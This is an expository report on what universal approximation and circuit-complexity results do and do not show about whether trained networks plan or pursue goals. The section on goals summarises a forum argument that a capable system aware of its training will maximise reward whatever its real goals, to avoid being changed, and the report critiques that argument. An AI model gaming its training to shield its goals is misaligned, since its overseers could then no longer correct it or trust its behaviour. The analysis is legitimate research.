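# What Expressivity Results Do and Do Not Show About Learned Goal-Directed Behaviour

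## Background: four kinds of claim about a network, and what counts as planning

An expressivity result is a theorem about which functions a neural network can compute, exactly or approximately, with some setting of its weights. People now cite these theorems in debates about AI safety, some to argue that a trained network can contain a planner with a goal of its own and others to argue that it cannot. Whether either argument works depends on what the theorem covers, and it is easy to mistake the claim that was proved for a stronger one that sounds similar.

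### A network as a family of functions

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. Each unit in it multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The units are arranged in layers, each working on the output of the one before, and the number of layers is the network's depth. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. With its weights fixed, a network computes one particular function, written f_θ, where θ is the full list of weights. An architecture is a layout of units with the weights left unspecified, so it corresponds to the set of functions f_θ for all possible θ.

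Marcus Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, starts with the smallest case, a single unit introduced in 1943 that outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches zero and 0 otherwise. The unit can compute only functions that divide the input space in two with one straight cut, so it cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Adding a layer removes this limit. The course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) show that layered networks can compute any Boolean function, meaning any rule from strings of bits to yes or no.

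Training selects one function from the set. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and computes a single number, the loss L, that measures the network's error on a collection of examples. It then computes how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers L: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. Repeating this many times traces one path through the set of functions, and the size of the set does not determine where that path ends.

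### The four claims

Let f be some function of interest, say the rule that gives the best first turn for every pair of street corners in a town. Four claims about f and a network, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. **Some weights compute f.** There exists a θ for which f_θ equals f, or differs from it by less than a stated error.
2. **Training finds such weights.** For a named training method with an affordable amount of computation and as many examples as it can use, most runs end at a θ of that kind.
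3. **Training finds them from feasible data.** Claim 2 still holds when the number of examples is one that somebody could actually collect.
4. **The trained network computes f by planning towards a goal.** Claim 3 holds, and the computation inside the trained network predicts the consequences of several options and compares them by how well they serve the goal.

Each claim includes the one before it and adds a condition. A proof that no weights compute f therefore refutes all four, while a proof that some weights compute it leaves the last three open. The claims also differ in their quantifiers. Claim 1 requires only one point in a weight space that may have billions of dimensions, whereas Claim 2 is about most runs of a particular procedure. Claim 4 cannot be determined from f alone, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

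Hutter's single unit already separates claim 1 from claim 2. Its output is flat except at the jump, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot adjust the weights. The right weights exist, and an older method, the perceptron rule, can learn them, so the failure comes from using gradient descent with this particular unit. Hutter writes that "representation is necessary but not sufficient for learnability." A less artificial case is parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that standard networks can compute parity at a size proportional to the length of the string, and shows that gradient descent cannot learn the whole class of such networks in polynomially many steps. This worst-case result guarantees that some hard target exists, but most targets could still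 be easy.

Claim 2 requires weights that compute f, but these need not be the weights used in the proof of claim 1. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) constructs weights that make a network carry out sets of if-then rules. In its experiments, gradient descent ended far from the constructed weights, yet accuracy on inputs unlike the training data could still be substantial. The two claims can also coincide. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) studied a small network for which a simple arithmetic condition determines exactly which tasks it can represent. All 510 training runs on tasks the network could not represent failed. Of the 75 runs on representable tasks, 74 succeeded, and the remaining run succeeded with longer training.

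A panel of twenty switches and a lamp, wired so that an arbitrary half of the settings light the lamp, illustrates the difference between claims 2 and 3. There are 2²⁰ settings, about a million. A network with one hidden unit per setting, active only for that setting, can learn the whole table by gradient descent, since each output weight affects the answer for only one setting. A million units is a modest size for a computer. But no setting carries any information about another, so a network trained on half the table would do no better than chance on the rest. If testing one setting takes a day, collecting the full training set takes about 2,870 years. Hutter makes the point more generally, noting that a network with T hidden units can fit any T data points exactly, but the theorem doesn't constrain its outputs anywhere else. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, considers the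 extreme case of allowing every function, which leads to counterexamples to quite basic operations, "let alone being able to learn".

The town example also shows the gap between the third and fourth claims. With fifty corners, there are 2,450 ordered pairs of start and destination, few enough to list with the best first turn for each. A network trained on the complete list could get every answer right by memorising it. The first three claims would then be true and the fourth false, even though people would normally compute this function by planning.

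### A finer ladder

Jeremy Bernstein, in a lecture at MIT, divides the problem of machine learning into three questions: whether a network that fits the data exists, whether one can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data. The statistician Cosma Shalizi draws finer distinctions in an online notebook entry, *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024). In condensed form its rungs are:

1. The set of functions contains f exactly.
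2. The set contains functions as close to f as one likes.
3. If f is the truth, f is the one function in the set with the lowest expected loss. Statisticians call this Fisher consistency.
4. No function in the set attains the lowest expected loss, but any sequence of functions whose loss approaches that limit also approaches f.
5. The functions that minimise the average loss on actual, finite data converge on f as the data grow. This is consistency.
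6. Some algorithm delivers estimates that converge on f.
7. Some tractable algorithm does.
8. The algorithm that people actually use, such as gradient descent, does.

The first two rungs are pure mathematics about sets of functions, and together they make up claim 1. Rungs 3 and 4 add probability and rung 5 adds data, but none of these covers how to do the minimising. Shalizi jokes that "argmin", the symbol for "whatever minimises this", lets a theoretical statistician leave that problem to someone else. Only the last three rungs cover it, and rung 8 comes closest to claim 2.

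Even rung 8 does not establish Claim 3. Convergence describes what happens as the data grow without limit, and a method can converge on f while needing more examples than anyone will ever have. The ladder does not cover Claim 4, which is about how the network computes a function, because every rung concerns only which function it computes.

### Decisions, policies and values

The standard setting for discussing planning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a number called the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for what comes next. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple example, a square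 grid in which an agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal cell and stays put if it runs into a wall.

For a delivery robot, the state might be the corner where it stands, the customer's address and a list of closed roads. The actions are the streets leading off that corner. The reward could be −1 for each street the robot travels and +10 for a delivery.

A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The definition doesn't restrict how the rule works, so a policy may read its output from a table or compute it with an hour of search.

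A value function gives the total reward to expect from each state onward under a given policy: V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where E is the average over chance and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, a corner three streets from the customer has value 10 − 3 = 7 under a policy that drives the robot straight there, and 10 − 5 = 5 under one that wanders through five streets. A table can also store a value for each action in each state. A robot with an accurate table of these values takes the best street at every corner by picking the action with the largest number. It looks farsighted, although it predicts nothing when it chooses, because the stored values already account for later rewards.

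### Planning and its stored results

Planning is choosing an action by computing the consequences of several candidate actions or routes and comparing them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give a version of this definition that investigators can test on a network's internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Under this definition, the agent must predict consequences somehow, but it does not need a separate, explicit model of the world.

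In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI company Conjecture, Beren Millidge contrasts this with amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation solves each new problem when it arrives. Given a problem x, it searches for the answer y that minimises some loss L(x, y), as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves from the current position. Amortised optimisation searches once, in training, for weights θ that make L(x, f_θ(x)) small on average over many problems. Each new problem then takes only one forward pass. The name comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the computation used in training is spread over every later use. An amortised policy maps situations directly to good actions because the search was done in training.

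Many systems mix the two. Millidge points to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which used learned guesses to guide its search. Planning can also take place only during training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes how the Dreamer system trains a policy on imagined sequences of events and then acts without running a planner. Training an amortised policy could even produce a network that itself searches over options and scores them by an objective represented inside it. Researchers call such a network a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, and Claim 4 is in effect the claim that training has produced one.

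We often can't distinguish these arrangements by their task scores. *LePlanner* (2026) compared an amortised controller with a search-based planner on four simulated control tasks, and the amortised controller succeeded more often on all of them. The paper notes that the two types can be distinguished by how much computation each decision takes, but not by success.

### The closed road

Two delivery robots work in the same town. One has memorised a route from the depot to each customer. The other has a street map and computes a route every morning. On ordinary days they make the same turns, so an observer could not tell them apart. If a road closes, the first robot reaches the barrier and has no further instructions, while the second removes the road from its map and computes another route.

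The test is good, but it can mislead in both directions. A robot could pass without planning if it had a stored route for each single-street closure, which in a town with a hundred streets takes only a hundred extra entries per customer. Storing every route becomes infeasible when several streets can close at once, because a hundred streets allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of open and closed. A detour is therefore evidence of planning only to the extent that the robot could not have stored the answer or generalised it from similar cases. A robot that does plan can also fail the test if its map is wrong or it has lost track of where it is.

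Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to this one in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes produced valid directions 99% of the time, but only 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. A larger model trained on random walks still produced valid directions 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns. But when they reconstructed a map from this second model's routes, it was full of impossible streets, which they took as evidence that the model lacked a coherent picture of the city.

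Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the internals of the random-wandering model and found an accurate map. They traced the model's errors to interference between overlapping representations of intersections, which made it lose track of its position. So the model's bad routes had not shown that its map was bad. This finding does not extend to the model trained on shortest routes, which they did not analyse and whose collapse was much worse. They also found an internal compass that encodes the direction of the destination and favours turns towards it. When they disabled it, the model still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. This compass steers towards a goal, but it is not planning by the definition above because it follows a bearing without comparing routes.

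### Goal-directed behaviour

That case is a reason to define goal-directed behaviour separately from planning. In this report, goal-directed behaviour means behaviour that keeps bringing about a certain outcome when circumstances change, whether or not an internal goal causes it.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a more formal behavioural definition from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision is goal-directed towards some measure of success to the extent that it can be predicted by assuming it optimises that measure. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such definitions struggle to separate neighbouring goals. For example, a mouse may take the same path through a maze whether it is after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score reflects only how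 well a formal model fits the system. This does not seem to justify giving up on the term, but it does mean that any claim of goal-directedness should name the outcome and the changes under which it persists.

Arghal and colleagues deliberately varied the conditions in which their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, navigated a grid. It performed equally well when they rotated or reflected the grid or swapped start and goal. When they added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Overall, its behaviour was directed at the goal cell, but it was also drawn towards an object that only looked useful. They argue that behaviour cannot establish an agent's internal goal, because an agent may fail for lack of ability, and one with a different goal may behave well because doing so temporarily serves that goal.

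### Three positions

The first position is that networks can represent any planner, because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function (the universal approximation theorem), and that a trained network may therefore contain one. The second is that networks of fixed depth cannot plan, because a forward pass with a set number of steps cannot carry out open-ended search. Millidge shares this doubt in part. The third is that whether a trained network plans depends on which functions gradient descent reaches and from how much data, regardless of what the network could represent.

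## The view that networks can represent any planner

The first position is that a planner is a function, so a large enough network can approximate it. This argument predates the debate about AI safety. In *Cognition and the Computational Power of Connectionist Networks*, Hadley (1999) describes how many connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, took the universal approximation theorem as conclusive evidence that feed-forward networks (those without loops) could closely approximate any mental computation. Hadley thought they had misread the theorem, and abstract planning was one of the abilities in dispute.

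### The theorem and its conditions

By the late 1980s, networks with a hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output, were doing well in applications. But nobody had proved in general that they were free of the sort of limit that Minsky and Papert had found in single-layer perceptrons in 1969. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved this in different ways.

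Let K be a closed and bounded region of d-dimensional space, g a continuous function from K to the real numbers, and ε any positive error. Let σ, the non-linear function inside each hidden unit, be continuous and not a polynomial. Then there exist a number of units k, input weights wⱼ, offsets bⱼ and output weights aⱼ such that

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

satisfies |G(x) − g(x)| < ε at every point x of K.

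Cybenko proved this for continuous σ that level off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other, with K the unit cube. Hornik and colleagues allowed any non-decreasing σ of that kind, even one with jumps, and any closed and bounded K. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) introduced the condition that σ not be a polynomial and showed that it is both necessary and sufficient. If σ is a cubic, every sum of units is a polynomial of degree at most three, so no number of units can make it follow a curve with ten peaks. They also showed that the offsets matter. Without them, a network of sine units can compute only odd functions, those with G(−x) = −G(x), so it cannot approximate the cosine.

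The number k can depend on g and ε, so the theorem does not mean that a single network can approximate every target. It means that for each target and tolerance, some network approximates the target to within that tolerance. A harder target or a smaller tolerance may need a larger network. Cybenko's version also puts no limit on the size of the weights.

A planner's choice of action can change abruptly, for example from "up" to "down" at a boundary, so a theorem about continuous functions does not directly cover it. A second theorem of Cybenko's shows that a network can match any division of the cube into finitely many regions, except on a set of points whose total volume can be made as small as one likes. The theorem does not control where those points lie, so they could be the few junctions at which a wrong turn is fatal. A safer route is to approximate the planner's scores and have the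 agent pick the move with the best score. If the score is the number of steps left to the goal, unequal scores differ by at least 1, so an agent whose network gets every score right to within less than 0.5 will always pick a best move.

### How the proof works, and what it costs

The simplest proof approximates the target function g with steps. If g is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and its slope never exceeds M, the interval can be cut into cells of width ε/M. Each cell boundary gets a unit that outputs 0 until x reaches the boundary and 1 from there on. That unit's output weight is the change in g since the previous boundary. For any x, the active units add up to the value of g at the left edge of x's cell. Since g can't change by more than M × ε/M = ε within a cell, the error is at most ε. This takes M/ε units, rounded up.

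For g(x) = x² and ten cells, the network outputs 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.09 at x = 0.37, which is 0.3². The true value is about 0.137. The error is largest just below x = 1, where it approaches 0.19.

Networks of smooth units can do this too. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, shows that a sigmoid unit with an input weight of 999 is practically a step function, and that two such steps with opposite output weights make a rectangular bump of any chosen height. A row of these bumps approximates the target function, as a bar chart would. The chapter calls this construction "a lookup table for the function".

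The table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid of spacing 0.1 has 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two and 10 billion in ten. Sutherland gives the general count as 1/δᵈ for spacing δ in d dimensions, and adds that the exponential growth is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions. Cybenko suspected in 1989 that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

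Some target functions are even harder to approximate. Almira, Lopez-de-Teruel and colleagues (2018), in *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks*, proved that for any sequence of errors that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a continuous function of two or more inputs that one-hidden-layer networks approximate no faster. For example, if the sequence is 1/(1 + log₁₀ n), where n is the number of units, there is a continuous function for which an error of 0.1 takes at least a billion units and an error of 0.05 at least 10¹⁹.

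Some special classes of target function need far fewer units. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes Barron's 1993 theorem, which shows that a network with k units can achieve an average squared error of order 1/k for functions that do not oscillate too much. However, the constant multiplying 1/k can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so someone would have to show that it is small for a given planner's function.

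### The transformer version

Language models are transformers, which the 1989 theorems do not cover directly. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for transformers in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (pieces of text, each represented as a list of numbers) and lets each token draw on the others through a mechanism called attention. Without markers of the tokens' positions, it cannot use their order, so if the input tokens change places, the outputs change places in the same way. A planner needs order, since "left, then right" and "right, then left" lead to different places. Yun and colleagues proved that with position markers, transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a closed and bounded domain. The width stays fixed while the number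 of layers grows. The error is averaged over the domain, so the network may still be far off in a small part of it.

The proof again uses a table. As *An EM Approach to Non-autoregressive Conditional Sequence Generation* (2020) explains, the proof first replaces the target with a function that is constant on each cell of a grid. Attention layers then give each token a number that depends on the entire sequence, so that two tokens share a number only if their sequences are identical. Feed-forward layers turn each number into the desired output, a step that *Sampled Transformer for Point Sets* (2023) describes similarly. For sequences of ten numbers, each cut into ten intervals, the construction has to distinguish 10 billion sequences.

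### The strongest case for the view

The weakness in the case so far is the size of the networks. We learn little about AI from a result that requires a network with more units than there are atoms on Earth. But proponents can appeal to better results.

One result is the exact fit that Hutter describes, in which n hidden units reproduce any table of n entries. Hornik and colleagues proved it in 1989. Sutherland states another, a standard result from circuit theory. If a program answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits in at most T steps, some network of size proportional to T² gives the same answers. For example, a program can find shortest paths in a 10 by 10 maze by spreading out from the start one step at a time. It visits each of the 100 cells at most once and checks four neighbours each time, which makes at most 400 checks. If bookkeeping brings this to 10,000 elementary steps,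 the corresponding network has on the order of 10⁸ units for each bit of the answer, which is large for a maze but well within the size of networks that people build.

This second result supports the view in a way that universal approximation does not. The usual construction copies the program's steps into successive layers, so the network works through the same search as the program and would count as a planner by the definition in the background section. Planners therefore exist among the settings of the weights, and not only imitations of planners. (The number of layers grows with the running time, which is where the second position begins its attack.)

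A comparable result holds for problems that involve chance. The Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that networks can approximate its solutions "without the curse of dimensionality", meaning that the networks' size need not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The construction starts from networks that reproduce the environment's random transitions and combines many copies of them into one network that estimates a value for every action. The result therefore depends on having a compact model of the environment, but given one, a network of manageable size can also approximate values that account for the future.

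These results refute the claim that no network of this kind could compute a planner's input-output behaviour. Prominent sceptics no longer make that claim. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) treats universal approximation as the first theoretical reply to its case against machine intelligence, and grants that representational capacity "is not the bottleneck". It still objects that nothing in the theorem shows that the right function "can be learned or even specified" for complex systems. For a maze, the function is easy to specify, so the objection that matters is the one about learning.

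### A maze and a table

A network that can represent a planner does not necessarily plan. In a fixed 10 by 10 maze, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of position and goal. By the theorem of Hornik and colleagues, a network with 10,000 hidden units can store the best next move for every pair exactly. This network satisfies the universal approximation theorem with zero error, but it does no planning, like the network that memorised the town's street corners.

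If the walls can vary, each of the 100 cells may be open or blocked, and the network receives the layout as part of its input. There are 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, or about 10³⁰, so a table with one entry for each combination of layout, start and goal has about 10³⁴ entries. Leaving out combinations where the start or goal is blocked reduces this to roughly 3 × 10³³. A network with a trillion weights that stored one entry per weight would hold about one in 10²² of the full table's entries. If such a network does well on randomly drawn mazes, it cannot be using a complete table and must contain some more compact way of computing moves from layouts.

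But that conclusion comes from counting table entries, not from universal approximation. The theorem holds for both mazes, and its proof constructs a table for each. Ruling out the table also doesn't establish that the network searches, since a network could get most mazes right by combining a sense of direction with rules about dead ends. The theorem has no bearing on whether training tends to produce search in such conditions.

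### Outside the bounded region

The ten-cell network for x² has an error of at most 0.19 between 0 and 1. At x = 2 its output is still 0.81, the height of the last step, while the target is 4. This is consistent with the theorem, which constrains the network only on K. Infinitely many continuous functions agree with x² between 0 and 1 but differ from it beyond 1, and the construction in the proof gives the same ten units for all of them. A larger network of such units can't approximate x² everywhere, because a finite sum of units that level off is bounded, while x² grows without limit.

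An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how easily people make this mistake. The post *the extrapolation problem*, from the era of the language model GPT-3, argued that networks fail outside the region their training data cover, and that more data would not help: "An algorithm that can't extrapolate is an algorithm that can't extrapolate. Period." A commenter objected that "NNs are universal function approximators", so a large enough network with the right weights could approximate "the 'extrapolation' function". The same commenter conceded that this was "pretty much assuming away the entire problem", since there is no guarantee that any algorithm would find those weights. Another reader replied that a universal approximation theorem has to hold for all functions, whereas "extrapolation inherently involves guessing a specific function". A third, who said they were a professor of machine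 learning, added: "Universal fn approx assumes bounded domain, which basically means it is about interpolation."

This last reply treats K as the region that the training data cover, but the two can differ. Even if every training example lies below 1, one can choose K to be the interval from 0 to 2 and build a step network that is accurate on all of it. So the first commenter has a point against "never". A rule that takes in some data and a new case and returns a prediction is also a function, and if it is continuous and its inputs are bounded, some network approximates it. But one has to specify the rule. After 1, 2, 4 the next number may be 8, if each term doubles, or 7, if the gaps grow by one. There are networks that continue the sequence either way, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other. The post also limited its claim to "today's methods", and a proof that suitable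 weights exist cannot refute a claim about methods.

Hadley's objection to the connectionists extends to inputs with no maximum length. Logic and mathematics contain infinitely many formulas. To feed them all to a fixed number of units, one must code them as numbers within a finite range, so some codes will be arbitrarily close together. Two neighbouring codes can stand for a theorem and a false formula, and a small numerical error then turns one into the other. A feed-forward network also finishes after a fixed number of layers, whereas a program that searches for a proof may run for ever. Church proved that no procedure can determine for every formula whether a proof exists.

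This seems right, and it defeats the claim about "any mental computation" if one takes that claim literally. It matters less for AI systems, whose inputs have a maximum length. Hadley anticipates the reply that every physical computer is finite and answers that one can add memory to a computer without altering its program, while adding units to a network changes the function it computes. That difference is real, but it does not show that a network must fail on inputs up to some stated length. A network that writes down intermediate results and reads them back is also a different case. Sutherland gives an example with limited input length, in which some network closely approximates the next bit of a very smart human's response to any text of at most 128,000 bytes, and adds that "there's also a really really big decision tree that can do that."

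### Polynomials can do it too

The remark about decision trees also applies to many other methods. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, and the result extends to functions of several variables. The forum post *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* lists Gaussian processes (a statistical method for fitting curves) and lookup tables alongside polynomials, and argues that universal approximation does not distinguish neural networks from any of them.

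If we number the 10,000 pairs in the fixed maze and the four moves, a single polynomial of degree at most 9,999 passes through all the correct answers, yet nobody would expect to find a goal in its coefficients. If universality were a reason to expect planners inside trained networks, it would be an equally good reason to expect them inside fitted polynomials. Any reason to expect them in networks must therefore come from something that networks do not share with polynomials. The post looks for that reason in how well the depth of deep networks suits tasks made of successive steps.

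Hornik and colleagues overreached slightly on the same point when they concluded that the successes of networks in applications were "not just flukes" but reflected the networks' universal approximation capabilities. The theorem removes one possible obstacle to success, but it cannot explain why networks succeed where other universal methods do worse. They were more careful about failure, listing "inadequate learning" among the possible causes. Leshno and colleagues wrote that their paper "does not concern learning".

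### From any function to any goal

Universality also appears as background in arguments about what AI systems will want. The post *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, written for newcomers, states that "a large enough neural network can approximate any algorithm", and that nobody controls which algorithms training will produce. Its main argument is that a sufficiently capable system that knows it is in training will seek maximum reward whatever its ultimate goals are, because otherwise training would change it. On this argument, rewards cannot select between goals, so the system ends up with goals that are random from its developers' point of view.

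A commenter replied that the theorem "buys us a lot less than most people think it does", because it requires a bounded domain. The post's writer answered that for any set of inputs and outputs there is a network that approximates them in a single pass, and that the rest was a technicality. The writer has the stronger argument about boundedness, because people also deal with a bounded range of situations and still have goals.

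The word "algorithm" is a problem because the theorem is about functions. In the fixed maze, the table and the search program are different algorithms that compute the same function. The theorem guarantees that for each goal, some set of weights approximates the behaviour of an agent with that goal on bounded inputs. But according to the post itself, capable agents with different goals "output identical behavior" during training. Since they all compute the same function on the training inputs, a theorem about functions can't show that one of these agents is more likely than another, or that any of them is more likely than a network without goals. In the fixed maze, the 10,000-entry table would also earn full reward.

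## The view that fixed-depth networks cannot plan

A network that copies a maze-solving program step by step needs more layers the longer the program runs. Real networks have a fixed number of layers, while a search can take any number of steps. On the second position, a forward pass therefore cannot plan. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* brought a version of this view to the general public, reporting that recent results suggest "a hard limit" to what language models can do. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), goes further and claims that accuracy has a ceiling "set by architecture alone", which training cannot change.

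The formal argument for the view comes from circuit complexity theory. An informal argument is that search needs loops and a feed-forward network has none.

### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Each gate computes one bit from the input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate gives the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives the example of a gate that tests whether its input has at most three ones. It outputs 0 on 110011, which has four.

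A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so handling every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. TC0 is the set of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by a family of threshold circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of n and whose depth stays constant. Theorists usually also require that a simple program can print the circuit for each n, since otherwise the circuits could have built-in answers to problems that no program can solve. All the gates at one level can work at the same time, so with enough hardware a problem in TC0 takes the same number of steps however long the input is.

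In a transformer's forward pass, each attention layer compares every token with all the others, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average. This requires multiplications, exponentials, a division and a sum over all n tokens. Threshold circuits can do all of these in constant depth, including the sum, which a person would work out one number at a time. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that they can also compute the other parts of a transformer in constant depth. A stack of L layers therefore needs depth proportional to L, which is constant as long as L does not grow with n.

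Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the transformer stores each number in about log n bits, so a transformer with more precise arithmetic might have exceeded the limit they proved. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, mostly ruled this out by proving the same result for numbers whose length in bits grows as any fixed power of n. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes a conjecture that would make the limit tighter, which is that transformers cannot solve some problems in TC0 either.

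### Why reachability seems to lie outside

Anyone who can plan routes can also solve the reachability problem, which is to decide whether a graph (points joined by links) contains a path from a given start to a given target.

Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a route exists from one point to another, such as between two corners in a town with one-way streets. A walker who always guessed the right street could solve it with very little memory. The walker would keep track of only the current corner and the number of steps taken, and would give up after as many steps as there are corners. If there are n corners, each of these numbers takes about log n bits. NL is the class of problems that a guessing machine can solve with memory proportional to log n, and L is the class for machines that cannot guess. Reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that if it belongs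 to L, so does everything else in NL. Most theorists believe that L is smaller than NL, but nobody has proved it.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, connect this to networks with a simple observation. An ordinary program can compute any number in a transformer's first layer by looping over the tokens with a few counters and a running total. For the second layer it runs the same loops again, recomputing each first-layer value when it needs it and then discarding it. Each further layer adds a few counters, so for a fixed number of layers the memory stays proportional to log n. If a forward pass solved reachability on graphs of every size, this program would too, and L would equal NL. (If all streets are two-way, reachability is known to be in L, and the argument has to rely on another conjecture, that TC0 is smaller than L.)

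Merrill and Sabharwal also list "AI planning" among the problems that transformers cannot solve perfectly. Here, planning means working from a list of rules for actions, which can describe a world with exponentially more states than the list has lines. This result requires no conjecture, because such problems provably need more than logarithmic memory. But every known algorithm also takes exponential time on the worst of them, so the difficulty is hardly specific to neural networks.

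### Composing functions

Peng and colleagues also proved a bound that does not rely on a conjecture, but it applies only to a single layer. In their example, the prompt contains the facts that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771, and the layer has to give the birthday of Frédéric's father. In general, the prompt lists a function g (each person's father) and a function f (each person's birthday), both with n entries, and the layer has to find f(g(x)). Suppose the layer has H attention heads, each of which outputs d numbers of p bits. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, the layer must get some questions wrong.

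The proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye holds the table for f, Grace holds the table for g, and Xavier holds x and has to answer. Together they can compute the layer's output, because each head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums over tokens. For each head, Faye adds up the terms for her tokens and sends Xavier d numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator, so her message is H(d + 1)p bits long. She doesn't know g(x), so her message must encode her whole table. There are nⁿ possible tables, so this takes n log₂ n bits. If her message is shorter, two different tables produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which is right where they differ.

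With 16 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the message has 16 × (64 + 1) × 16 = 16,640 bits. A table of 2,048 entries needs 2,048 × 11 = 22,528 bits. The paper's formula puts the error rate on random tables at 8.7% or more. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) applies the same argument to one layer of a state-space model, an alternative architecture that carries a running summary from token to token.

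The proof does not extend to two layers, because the first layer can look up the father and the second can look up his birthday. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gives a harder task for every fixed number of layers L. The task chains L functions, and the prompt lists the last function first and puts the question at the end. In decoder-only transformers, the kind behind current language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model must process the functions without using the question. The paper proves that L layers cannot solve the task whenever Hdp is at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, while L + 1 layers can at a very modest size. This was the first bound for multi-layer transformers that did not depend on an unproved conjecture.

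The theorem is much weaker for real networks than it sounds, because the exponent is tiny: 1/256 for two layers. The dimensions in the last example give Hdp = 16 × 64 × 16 = 2¹⁴, so the theorem applies to a two-layer network of that size only if the prompt has at least 2³⁵⁸⁴ tokens, or about 10¹⁰⁷⁹. It shows that an extra layer can matter enormously in principle, but it does not limit any network that somebody could run.

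The bound also depends on tokens not seeing later ones. When all tokens can see each other, as in an encoder, about log L layers are enough for the same task. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that proving lower bounds for encoders would bring a breakthrough on circuits that theorists have so far been unable to achieve. The reliance on conjectures is therefore unlikely to end soon.

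### A thousand steps in ten rounds

It is tempting to think that finding a route of 1,000 streets takes 1,000 rounds of computation, one for each street. A method called path doubling needs ten. Let B₀(i, j) be true if i and j are the same corner or a street leads from i to j. Then repeat one rule:

Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) is true if there is some corner k for which Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j) are both true.

After r rounds, Bᵣ(i, j) is true exactly when a route of at most 2ʳ streets leads from i to j. Take a single road with corners numbered 0 to 1,000. The first round connects corner 0 to corner 2, the second to corner 4, and the ninth to corner 512. The tenth round connects corner 0 to corner 1,000, using corner 512 as the midpoint k. With about 1,000 corners, there are a million pairs and 1,000 possible midpoints for each, so every round makes a billion checks. The checks within a round do not depend on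 each other, so they can all happen at once, given enough hardware.

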